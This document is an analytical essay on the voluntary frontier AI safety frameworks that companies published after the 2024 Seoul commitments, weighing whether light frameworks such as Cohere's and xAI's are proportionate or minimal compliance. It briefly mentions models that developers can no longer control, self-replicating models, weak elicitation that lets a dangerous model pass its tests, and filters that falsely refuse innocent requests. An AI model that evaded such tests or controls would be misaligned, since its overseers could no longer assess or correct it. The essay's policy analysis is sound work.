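# Lighter AI safety frameworks: proportionate to risk or minimal compliance?

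## The Seoul commitments and the lighter frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. These risks include models that help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and models that their developers can no longer control. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that year, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined in February 2025.

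Companies' responses to the pledge vary widely. Some set out which tests they run, what result would stop a release and who decides. Others produced thin frameworks, which contain few specific, binding or testable commitments, whatever their length. Defenders of the lighter documents often argue that the companies behind them are followers, whose best models are less capable than the best released models of the same date and therefore less dangerous. Critics answer that a thin framework is mainly an easy way to look responsible to governments.

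### How a threshold works

Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards or stop. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) sets one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when its expert-level, interactive instruction can enable a non-specialist to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The instruction has to add materially to what that person could already get from published research or from tools such as internet search. Amazon's wording is typical. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, found that companies typically used slight variations on one core threshold for biological weapons: significant help to people with limited scientific expertise, compared with other available resources.

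Before releasing a model, Amazon runs "maximal capability evaluations" to find the limit of what the model can do. One method is the uplift study, which compares the results of a group that does a task with the model and a group that does it without. If the model reaches Amazon's threshold, the testers report to the senior vice president in charge, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Amazon then adds protections. Some, such as filters that block harmful requests and answers, keep users from using the dangerous ability. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amazon tests again to check whether the protections hold, and senior leaders decide whether to release the model. If the protections do not hold, Amazon promises to withhold the model until it has better ones.

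The whole sequence depends on the first test. Testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do is called elicitation. When elicitation is weak, a dangerous model passes as harmless and no safeguard takes effect.

### What the companies promised

The pledge itself is short. The text, which appears in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), consists of eight numbered commitments with a preamble and a closing paragraph of definitions; AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, reproduces it in full. The signatories undertook to do the following:

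- assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one;
- explain how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds;
- lay down in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
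- keep investing in their ability to do all this, and assign people and sufficient resources to it;
- tell the public how they are carrying it out, and what part outsiders play in checking it.

They also promised to show how they had done this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, described the agreement more simply as companies setting levels of risk beyond which they would not release their models. The written commitment is broader than her description because it covers development as well as release. But it is voluntary, and there is no inspector and no penalty for breaking it.

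The most important passage for followers is at the end of the commitments, where the signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" and added that every reference to a model means a frontier model only. Read literally, this exempts followers from nearly all the commitments. A company whose best model is a year behind the leaders has no frontier model, so it has nothing to assess or halt. Even a leading developer would drop out of scope whenever a rival overtook it.

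Probably no one intended this literal reading. When the UK government announced the pledge, it said that each company would publish a framework if it had not already done so. The sixteen included firms such as Samsung and Naver, which were not building the most advanced models of 2024, and on the literal reading they would have committed to nothing on the day they signed. On a more sensible reading, the definition exempts models rather than companies, so every signatory must publish a framework but has to apply its tests and safeguards only once it has a frontier model. This still leaves a gap, because the frontier moves up each time someone builds a better model, while a threshold for intolerable risk stays tied to a particular harm. A model can therefore fall outside the commitments when others overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

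Nothing else in the text explicitly scales effort to risk. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. It softens the duties to assess models before and during training, to use internal and outside evaluations, to consult home governments about thresholds, and to share confidential details with them, but not the duty to set thresholds or the promise to halt. The text mentions proportion only where it lets companies withhold information whose publication would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Signatories may also change their approaches later if they explain the changes publicly. A follower that wants to do less therefore has a strong argument from the definition of frontier AI and rather weak ones from the rest of the text. The closing paragraph also discourages vagueness at any level of capability, because it says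 that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

### Who published, and who did not

The list of signatories grew once, to twenty, when the UK government updated its page on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the new signatories were the chipmaker Nvidia, the American coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

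| Signatory | Document | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
| Google (DeepMind) | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 |
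| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | 10 February 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | by March 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance practices | by December 2025 |
| Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework | by December 2025 |
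| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None as of December 2025 | |

IBM and Samsung are hard to classify. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the published documents, lists both separately from the rest. IBM described its existing AI governance and did not write a framework for severe risks. Samsung wrote what it calls a safety framework, but it is for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

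That leaves twelve frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. METR counted twelve in both March and December 2025. The Paris deadline prompted a burst of publication, but none of the companies that missed it published a framework in the following nine months. Two of them still had none by mid-2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. It found no published framework from Mistral, the leading European developer, or Zhipu, now called Z.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, never signed the commitments and had no framework either. Since some companies have published nothing, even a thin framework goes some way beyond the minimum.

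### The lighter frameworks

Seven of the twelve frameworks come up often in the argument over light frameworks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. Microsoft first published its framework in February 2025 and set out the current version in *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). It calls its approach "targeted and proportional". It runs general benchmarks on its most advanced models and looks closely for dangerous abilities only where the scores warrant it. It then rates each ability low, medium, high or critical, and promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

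xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started with a placeholder. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) ran to eight pages, and the company expected it to apply only to future models not yet in development. Where the thresholds should have stood, the draft had "X%" and an example figure. xAI planned an update within three months; xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) bears the date 20 August, more than six months on. Two later versions, from December 2025 and June 2026, carry a new title and lean on Californian and European rules.

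The other four come from companies with narrower businesses or smaller models. Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* sorts models by what they can do, where customers will use them and how independently they act, and it even covers systems that monitor stock in a shop. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to other businesses, describes its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) as an approach to helping those businesses build secure products, and its announcement of 11 February 2025 links the framework to its industry commitments. The dangers METR found in the framework are malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Mass-casualty weapons are not among them. Magic lists cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and potentially biological weapons, and promises to build detailed tests for these before it deploys frontier coding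 models. Naver, a South Korean internet company, divides its concerns into loss of control and misuse.

METR checked all twelve frameworks for nine elements. Every one of the twelve has some safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and some plan for updates. The seven differ in the harder parts:

| Framework | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Full elicitation in tests | Timing of tests |
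|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No | No |

METR made this comparison in December 2025, before the latest revisions by Microsoft and xAI. It records whether a framework includes each element, not how strong that element is. Even so, it shows gaps between the frameworks and the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised to set thresholds, but three of these seven companies set none. The signatories also promised to stop both development and deployment in the extreme case, but only Microsoft has conditions for both. On this evidence, the seven frameworks do not form one group. Microsoft's has every element METR looked for, so any lightness must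 be in its wording, while Cohere's is a different kind of document.

### The dispute

Defenders of light frameworks appeal to proportionality, the principle that safety effort should rise with the risk a developer's models pose. They argue that if a follower's model adds little to what people can already do with better ones, elaborate tests and safeguards would be expensive and protect nobody. Critics see minimal compliance, the least a company can do and still say that it kept its word. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, rated the signatories around the time of the Paris summit and concluded that companies had fallen short of their promises, although it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks (Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). A third group accepts that today's follower models may be fairly harmless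 but wants fuller frameworks now, because tests and safeguards take time to build and a follower may need them sooner than it expects.

Much of this depends on facts: how far followers trail, whether a trailing model can still do serious harm, whether promised safeguards arrive in time, and how much many small risks add up to. It also depends on what counts as thin, and page count is a poor guide to that. Amazon's framework sets out thresholds, safeguards and lines of responsibility in five pages. Terms such as "material uplift" leave room for judgement, but a reader can tell what sort of finding would delay a release. Microsoft's current version is three times as long and lists five dangerous abilities, but it has no thresholds for two of them, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for those two.

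xAI's versions make the point within a single company. The example figure in the first draft for a test of practical virology skills was a ceiling of 15%, at a time when the best language models scored 35.4%. Had xAI adopted that number, anyone able to run the test could have checked whether a model kept to it. The version of June 2026 is longer and covers more ground, with sections on risk modelling, safety margins and incident reports, and xAI commits in it to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. It does not give a score at which they would stop being so. Vagueness is not peculiar to followers, either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of all twelve, found commitments loose enough that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept them, and the Future of Life Institute, writing of frameworks that include those of Anthropic, OpenAI and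 Google DeepMind, complained of "weak teeth".

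## The case for proportionality

Defenders of lighter frameworks start from an idea that the strictest developers share: a model is dangerous because of what it can do. Capability thresholds make no sense without it, and a company whose models are far below them has nothing to protect yet. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Severe risk comes from capabilities. A model that is no use to a weapon-builder does not become a threat because its developer wrote a short policy.
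2. Followers' models lack the dangerous capabilities, or add little to what people can already get from better models and other tools.
3. Safety staff and money are limited, and smaller companies have less of both.
4. Work on the harms that models cause today competes for the same staff and money.

If all four are true, extensive safety procedures at a company behind the frontier add little safety and take effort away from other problems. A company that ran elaborate bioweapons tests on a mediocre model, while its product leaked customers' data or helped employers reject applicants unfairly, would have its priorities wrong. The idea has support beyond the companies that benefit from it, and even METR has drafted a template for developers behind the frontier.

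The expense is easiest to see in uplift studies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the published studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 used 100 participants, half of them with doctorates in biology. A follower with a weaker model would learn very little by repeating it. If the stronger model gave attackers no measurable help, the weaker one probably gives none either, so the follower can rely on the leader's result. This works only while that result is reassuring and the follower's model is weaker at biology specifically, not just on average.

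Safeguards have drawbacks too, because filters that stop dangerous requests also stop some innocent ones. Cohere counts these false refusals as a possible harm in themselves, and gives the example of a model that refuses more often to summarise CVs when they are not in English.

### Cohere's framework

Cohere left capability thresholds out of its framework on principle. It describes how other companies set them for weapons, autonomy and self-replication, and explains why it takes a different approach. It limits itself to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". In its announcement, the company said more bluntly, "We are not focused on speculative risks".

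The company held this view well before the Seoul summit. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, Cohere's co-founder and chief executive, called debates on AI and human extinction an "absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023). That September he explained to Axios (2023) why companies that sell AI to businesses need different rules from those that serve consumers. Cohere therefore did not invent its position to escape a summit pledge, although the position may be convenient as well as sincere.

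Cohere's main complaint is that research on catastrophic capabilities is immature and often lacks a clear account of how the harm would come about. On biological weapons, for example, it faults researchers for looking only at access to information and for not systematically comparing language models with other sources such as the internet. It links to the review by Peppin and colleagues for support. Three of the review's thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, one worked at Mistral, and the others came from universities and an independent research institute.

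The review supports the first criticism. A biological attack takes several steps, including forming the idea, obtaining materials, growing the agent and releasing it, but the studies tested only information-gathering and planning. The review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials for the rest. The second criticism is less fair, because three of the four studies in the review included a comparison with the internet. OpenAI found no statistically significant advantage for people who also had a language model. Nor did RAND, a research organisation, which randomly assigned 45 people to plan an attack with or without one. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not make clear whether it was statistically significant. The most alarming result came from an exercise with about a dozen students and no internet-only group.

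In early 2025, the published evidence mostly favoured Cohere's view of the models people had tested, but that evidence was not strong. A trial with 45 participants can easily miss a real effect, and Peppin and colleagues left open the possibility that later models would be more dangerous. They asked for better tests that covered the whole chain, while Cohere used the same gaps as a reason to leave such tests out of its framework.

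Later results were less reassuring. In May 2025, three months after Cohere published its framework, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance 2.53-fold in a trial on acquiring biological weapons, and it put stronger safeguards on the model. This isn't direct evidence about Cohere's models, but companies with less advanced models can no longer rely on reassuring results from the leading developers. They have to show that their own models are weaker in the relevant dangerous capabilities.

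The phrase "observable today" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to a dangerous capability or to the harm itself. A company can test a model's skill in virology now, even if no such harm has ever happened. Cohere's rule excludes that capability only if a risk has to have caused harm before it counts, and for mass-casualty weapons that would be too late.

### Risk in business settings

Cohere's other argument concerns where its models run. It sells to banks, manufacturers and public bodies, and it rates each harm by how likely and how bad it would be in that kind of setting:

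| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Misuse of a writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Misuse of a model to write code for cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

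The two low ratings are based on the controls employers usually place on how staff use company tools. This reasoning is sensible within limits, since an insurance clerk with a monitored account is unlikely to write malware. Cohere acknowledges that the same model would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

The low ratings describe the use of Cohere's models in offices, but people can also use them in other ways. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley's defence of open AI models* that the company signed an open letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Nick Frosst, another co-founder, wrote that Cohere releases such models and will keep doing so, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no IT department monitoring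 its use. Cohere also cannot see what paying customers do in fully private installations and relies on them to monitor use.

The setting in which models are used also does not show that they are weak. In a submission on the White House's AI action plan, Cohere wrote that performance on general uses and benchmarks was converging across developers. A company has commercial reasons to tell a government that it has caught up, and similar scores on general benchmarks do not prove similar skill in virology. Still, Cohere can hardly base an argument on trailing the leading developers in one document and play down the gap in another.

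### Present harms and limited money

Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, argued in an interview for AFP's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026) that time spent on catastrophe could go to tangible problems such as disruption to jobs, data privacy and the security of infrastructure. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter control of AI companies, similarly argues that fears about existential risk have often overshadowed material harms in policy fights. But it wants to hold companies to account for those harms rather than ask less of them.

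Cohere does work on present harms. It commissions outside penetration tests before significant releases, pays people who find security flaws, and tests for harmful output in the languages its customers use. Its framework is thin on severe risks but describes a good deal of ordinary security practice. The displacement argument also holds only if tests for severe risks would crowd out this work, which depends on the size of both the tests and the company.

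AFP put the value of the group Cohere was forming with the German developer Aleph Alpha at about $20 billion, so Cohere is not tiny. But BetaKit gave Anthropic's latest valuation as $965 billion, nearly fifty times as much, and it would be unreasonable to expect the same safety department at both. A valuation also doesn't show how much cash a company has to spend. Some tests, however, need far fewer resources than others. Recruiting fifty biologists might strain a company like Cohere, whereas running an existing set of virology or hacking questions on a new model takes a few engineers and some computing time. Limited resources are a good reason to start with tests that need few resources, but not to skip testing altogether.

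### A launch test with no ceiling

Cohere considers a model ready to launch when tests show no significant regressions against versions it has already launched, so that performance and security stay the same or improve. It calls this rule its "bright line". Staff investigate and fix any regression before release. The chief executive has delegated the final launch decision to the chief scientist. One of the tests is BOLD, a public benchmark for bias in the text a model writes, and Cohere publishes the results.

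Software companies routinely run regression tests because they take little effort and catch a common accident, in which an update breaks something that used to work. If a new model starts writing abusive text that the old one refused to write, Cohere should notice. The company also doesn't have to argue about how much risk is tolerable, because the rule uses the previous model as the standard.

The trouble is that a company can pass this test every time while its models grow steadily more dangerous. The expected harm from misuse is roughly a product of three things:

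expected harm = number of attempts × share of attempts that get the model's help × damage that the help makes possible

A safety regression test mostly measures how often a model helps with harmful requests. Suppose one model helps with 5 in every 100 malware requests, but its code rarely runs. Its successor also helps with 5 in 100, but its code works. The test would show no regression because the refusal rate is unchanged. Yet if working code makes each success ten times as damaging, the expected harm is ten times as high. Even if the successor helped with only half as many requests, the expected harm would still be five times as high, while its test results would show an improvement in both safety and performance.

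Gomez himself warned in a September 2026 essay that the skills a model uses to find weaknesses in a customer's code will also let it find them in someone else's. Cohere's customers pay for better coding, and a test that counts better coding as progress cannot also be used to flag it as a risk.

Cohere could reply that it would treat a jump in dangerous ability as a loss of security. The framework's wording might allow that reading, but it includes no test that would detect such a jump and sets no level at which it would matter. The rule works better for bias in hiring, since a model does not become more discriminatory simply by becoming more capable. For severe risks, the rule needs a fixed ceiling and some tests of dangerous abilities. Microsoft runs general benchmarks first and closer tests where the scores warrant them. This is also a form of proportionality, and it gives the company a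 way to find out when its models are no longer harmless.

### Who writes the rules

Gomez's essay, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, adds a political argument. Cohere published it on its website on 13 September 2026, a day after an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace at the frontier. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government to mediate between developers or to grant "a narrow waiver" from competition law for some safety discussions. In reply, Gomez accused a few dominant companies of using fear to win control over both the rules and the speed of the technology, and called the arrangement a cartel.

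Gomez accepts that "AI needs guardrails", and the dispute is over who writes them. His main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating firms for its capital rules without publishing criteria by which others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. Gomez also cites the exemption from competition law that European carmakers won in 1985, after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

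The worry soon had a specific target when OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the body as self-regulatory and modelled on the regulator of American brokers. The suspicion extends beyond rivals. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

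It is doubtful that the largest laboratories could hold a cartel together. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, thought their executives were too competitive. Their proposals for regulation also differ widely. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the proposals of five large developers and found that Anthropic wants an agency with the power to block a release, while Meta rejects any review before release. But the largest laboratories can make entry more expensive without agreeing on a common price or pace. If their own practices, such as large testing departments and expensive audits, became the standard, a small company would struggle to meet it however safe its models were.

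The usual reply is that rules can depend on a model's capability. A duty that begins when a model reaches a dangerous level would apply to a large company with a dangerous model but not to a small company with a harmless one. Google's proposal works somewhat like this, requiring a developer to certify its compliance before releasing a "significantly more capable" model. Who must certify, and how often, depends on which models the new one is compared with. If it is compared with the best models on the market, most companies behind the leaders are exempt, but if it is compared with the developer's own last model, a small company that improves quickly has to certify repeatedly. Lawmakers can also exempt companies by size, although a small company may still own a dangerous model.

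Capability rules do not fully remove Gomez's concern. Someone has to choose the tests and the cut-off, and each company has to pay for at least enough testing to show which side of the cut-off it is on. That cost weighs more on a small developer. Governments could reduce that cost by running the basic tests themselves, and they could keep the largest laboratories from choosing the tests alone. Brookings, a think tank, similarly argued that an earlier offer by the laboratories to help set standards was plainly self-serving, but not necessarily one-sided if governments implemented it properly.

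The essay is weaker as a defence of Cohere's own framework. The Seoul commitments left each signatory to write its own policy, and no cartel stopped Cohere from including a threshold for cyberattacks or a test of biological knowledge. The history of the rating agencies can also be used to argue either side. They failed partly because the companies they graded were paying them, and a developer that grades its own models has an even more direct conflict of interest.

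### How chemical plants do it

Scaling duties to hazard is normal in other dangerous industries. The European Union regulates chemical sites under the Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after an Italian town contaminated by a dioxin release in 1976. The directive sorts sites by the dangerous substances they hold. A site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine has to notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, the operator also has to produce a detailed safety report and an emergency plan, and give local authorities the information they need to plan for an accident that affects the surrounding area. Inspectors normally visit sites above the higher threshold every year and those between the two thresholds every three years. A site with 2 tonnes of chlorine and no other listed substances falls outside the directive.

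Hazard-scaling gives a low-risk operator fewer obligations, much as defenders of proportionality want. Nobody accuses a small waterworks of shirking because it has no plan for evacuating the town. But hazard-scaling does not support vague obligations, since even the lighter duties are definite enough for the authorities to check whether a site has sent its notification and has a policy.

Proportionality also depends on deciding how hazardous a site is before assigning any duties. Chemical operators report their own stocks, but they do not choose the list of substances or the threshold tonnages, and an inspector can check the tanks and delivery records. Measuring an AI model's hazard is different because the result depends on how hard the developer tests. A developer that tests half-heartedly gets a low score, which then excuses it from more rigorous testing. Proportional duties for AI therefore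 need a hazard classification that someone other than the developer can verify, based on tests strong enough to bring out what a model can do.

Cohere's ratings do not meet that standard. The "low" rating for malware is Cohere's own estimate, which the company calls illustrative, and depends on assumptions about how customers supervise their staff. An outsider who doubts the rating can download one of Cohere's open-weight models and try to make it write malware, but the framework does not specify what result would prove the rating wrong.

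## The case that thin frameworks are cheap signals

A framework that no outsider can test does little to control a model, but it can still be useful to the company that published it. Critics think thin frameworks exist because companies need something to show ministers, customers and journalists, and a short, vague document meets that need for very little money. If the critics are right, companies that justify a thin framework by saying their models are weak are making an excuse.

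### How a signal works

In economics, a signal is an action that gives an audience information about something it cannot observe. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using the job market as his example. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see whether the applicant has a degree. If studying is harder for less able people, fewer of them will find a degree worth the effort, so having one is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. If studying were equally hard for everyone, a degree would not be evidence of ability.

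Governments and customers are in the employer's position because they cannot see how careful an AI company is, but they can read its framework. Suppose a reputation for being careful is worth 3 to any company, and a detailed framework costs a careful company 1 and a careless one 4. The careful company already runs most of the tests and would hold back a dangerous model anyway, so it mainly has to write down what it does. The careless company would have to start testing and might have to delay a product it wants to sell. A vague framework costs either company 0.2.

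| Framework | Company | Cost | Net gain if readers take the framework as proof of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Careful | 1 | 2 |
| Detailed | Careless | 4 | −1 |
| Vague | Careful | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Vague | Careless | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Readers can trust a detailed framework because only the careful company gains from publishing one. Both companies gain from publishing a vague one, so both do, and readers can't tell which company is careful. Alert readers will then value a vague framework at less than 3, and at 1.5 if half of all companies are careful. Publishing one at a cost of 0.2 is still worthwhile, as long as readers assume the worst about a company that publishes nothing.

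These numbers also create a problem for the critics. A careful company gains 2 from a detailed framework and only 1.3 from a vague one, so it should choose the detailed one, and a vague framework would soon mark a company as careless. But if the audience counts documents without reading them, both kinds earn the same credit and vagueness reveals nothing. Vagueness may also fail to mark a company as careless if detail is expensive for reasons unrelated to care. A small, careful company with no testing department might have to pay 2.5 for a detailed framework, which leaves a gain of 0.5. It will prefer a vague framework if readers value one at more than 0.7. A thin framework is therefore poor evidence that a company is careful, but it does not prove that the company is careless.

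### Costs already paid and costs promised

Signals can be costly in different ways. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a government can make its intentions believable. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands with a public commitment that voters will punish it for abandoning. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies both ideas to AI and discusses two other kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems. Reducible costs come at the start, but the company can offset them over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can understand.

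Publishing a framework costs a company almost nothing. The expensive part is the work behind it, such as employing a testing team, giving outside testers early access to the model, and protecting the weights from theft. A company can show that it has paid for some of this work by publishing test results. This signal is imperfect, because a testing team costs a careless company as much as a careful one. The spending distinguishes them only because the careful company also wants to know the results.

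Most of what a framework contains is an attempt to tie hands. CSET puts public commitments to test and evaluate models in this category. How tightly such a commitment binds depends on two things:

expected cost of breaking a promise = chance that outsiders notice × damage to the company if they do

Suppose being caught breaking a promise would do a company 10 units of damage. If outsiders would notice half of all breaches, the expected damage from breaking it is 5. If loose wording means they would notice only one breach in fifty, the expected damage is 0.2. A promise not to release any model that scores above 40% on a named virology test is close to the first case, while a promise to release a model only if the risks are acceptable is close to the second, because the company decides what is acceptable. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI companies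 show good intentions, introduces the term "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it stands for.

Even a precise promise from a follower may be a weak signal. A promise to halt at a level far above a company's present models requires nothing of the company for now, so careful and careless followers can both make it. Readers can learn more from what a company has already spent on testing. Promises can also become more expensive to keep. CNAS (2025), a security policy think tank, expected AI companies' voluntary commitments to share information with the US government to prove insufficient as transparency became more expensive.

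### What a company gains by publishing

The Seoul pledge's deadline led to a burst of publication around the Paris summit. It gave companies a strong reason to publish a framework in time, but no extra reason to make it good. Cohere, for example, met the deadline without setting the thresholds it had promised.

The host governments had little reason to be strict, because they could claim success the day the companies signed. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told reporters it was "a world first" to have so many leading companies agree to the same commitments, which he said would ensure transparency and accountability. Most of the frameworks did not yet exist at the time. A government that has announced a success is unlikely to complain later that some of the documents are disappointing, and a company can expect this when it decides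 how much effort to put into its framework.

Access to politicians is another possible reward. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral met with heads of government and proposed a shared body to set standards, as Brookings reported. A company that wants to attend such meetings has an interest in looking responsible. But Mistral attended without having published a framework, so a framework was evidently not required, and commercial importance probably counted for more.

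Companies may also hope to put off regulation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argues that industries regulate themselves partly to show legislators that they can police their own members, and so avoid more expensive intervention. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that codes arose in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. AI fits that description fairly well. Governments can have their own reasons to go along. Brookings warned that purely technical standards would let governments appear to be acting while companies appeared accountable without being so.

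But delaying regulation benefits the whole industry, including companies that contributed nothing. Lenox notes that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. Each company therefore does best if the others write serious frameworks and it writes a light one. The same reasoning explains why some signatories wrote none. If the leading developers' frameworks already reassure legislators, one more thin document makes little difference.

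The commercial motive is easier to document. Cohere's framework fulfilled a pledge on severe risks, but it also helped to sell software. It opens by calling Cohere "the leading security-first enterprise AI company", then describes the company's deployment options and the industries it serves. Carahsoft, which sells technology to American public bodies, offers the framework as a white paper and describes it as "specifically designed for public sector deployment". In June 2025, Cohere (2025) announced a partnership to supply US and allied government and defence agencies, and cited the framework as an account of how it builds secure systems.

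It is legitimate to write a framework for buyers, who need to know how a supplier handles their data. But buyers mostly ask about leaks, access controls and reliability. A hospital choosing a system to summarise records has little reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen, since the hospital would not bear most of the damage. A framework written for such buyers will cover what they ask about, as Cohere's does.

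Powerful buyers can get more than a company's word. In May 2026 Cohere announced that its products had obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, which US agencies require for cloud services that handle some of their most sensitive unclassified data. Cohere obtained it through its partner Second Front, whose platform already had much of the necessary approval. FedRAMP authorisation involves outside assessment against set security requirements, so a company cannot obtain it just by describing its own practices. But it covers computer security, not whether a model would be dangerous if misused.

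Finally, lawyers have reason to prefer vague wording. If a company names a test score above which it will not release a model, and then releases one, customers and investors can argue that it misled them. A promise to consider risks carefully creates much less legal exposure, and fines for breaking a published framework widen the gap. Careful companies are exposed too, because tests are noisy and staff make mistakes. In the example above, suppose legal exposure reduces a careful company's gain from publishing a detailed framework from 2 to 1. The company would then do better with a vague one, which gives it 1.3. Punishing broken promises makes the remaining promises more believable, but it also encourages companies to promise less unless they are required to be specific.

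### Evidence from the chemical industry

Incentives explain why a company might publish an empty promise, but they do not show whether companies generally do. Older voluntary programmes offer some evidence, and economists have studied one of them, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care, in unusual detail.

The chemical industry's main trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes and more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have programmes for reducing waste but let them decide how much to cut, so in principle a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each chief executive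 signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care changed what companies did. They used the emissions reports that the government requires from American factories, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies took part in Responsible Care. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. They examined which companies joined and whether members improved faster than non-members.

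Companies that were dirtier than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. So were larger and well-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members accounted for the faster improvement after 1990.

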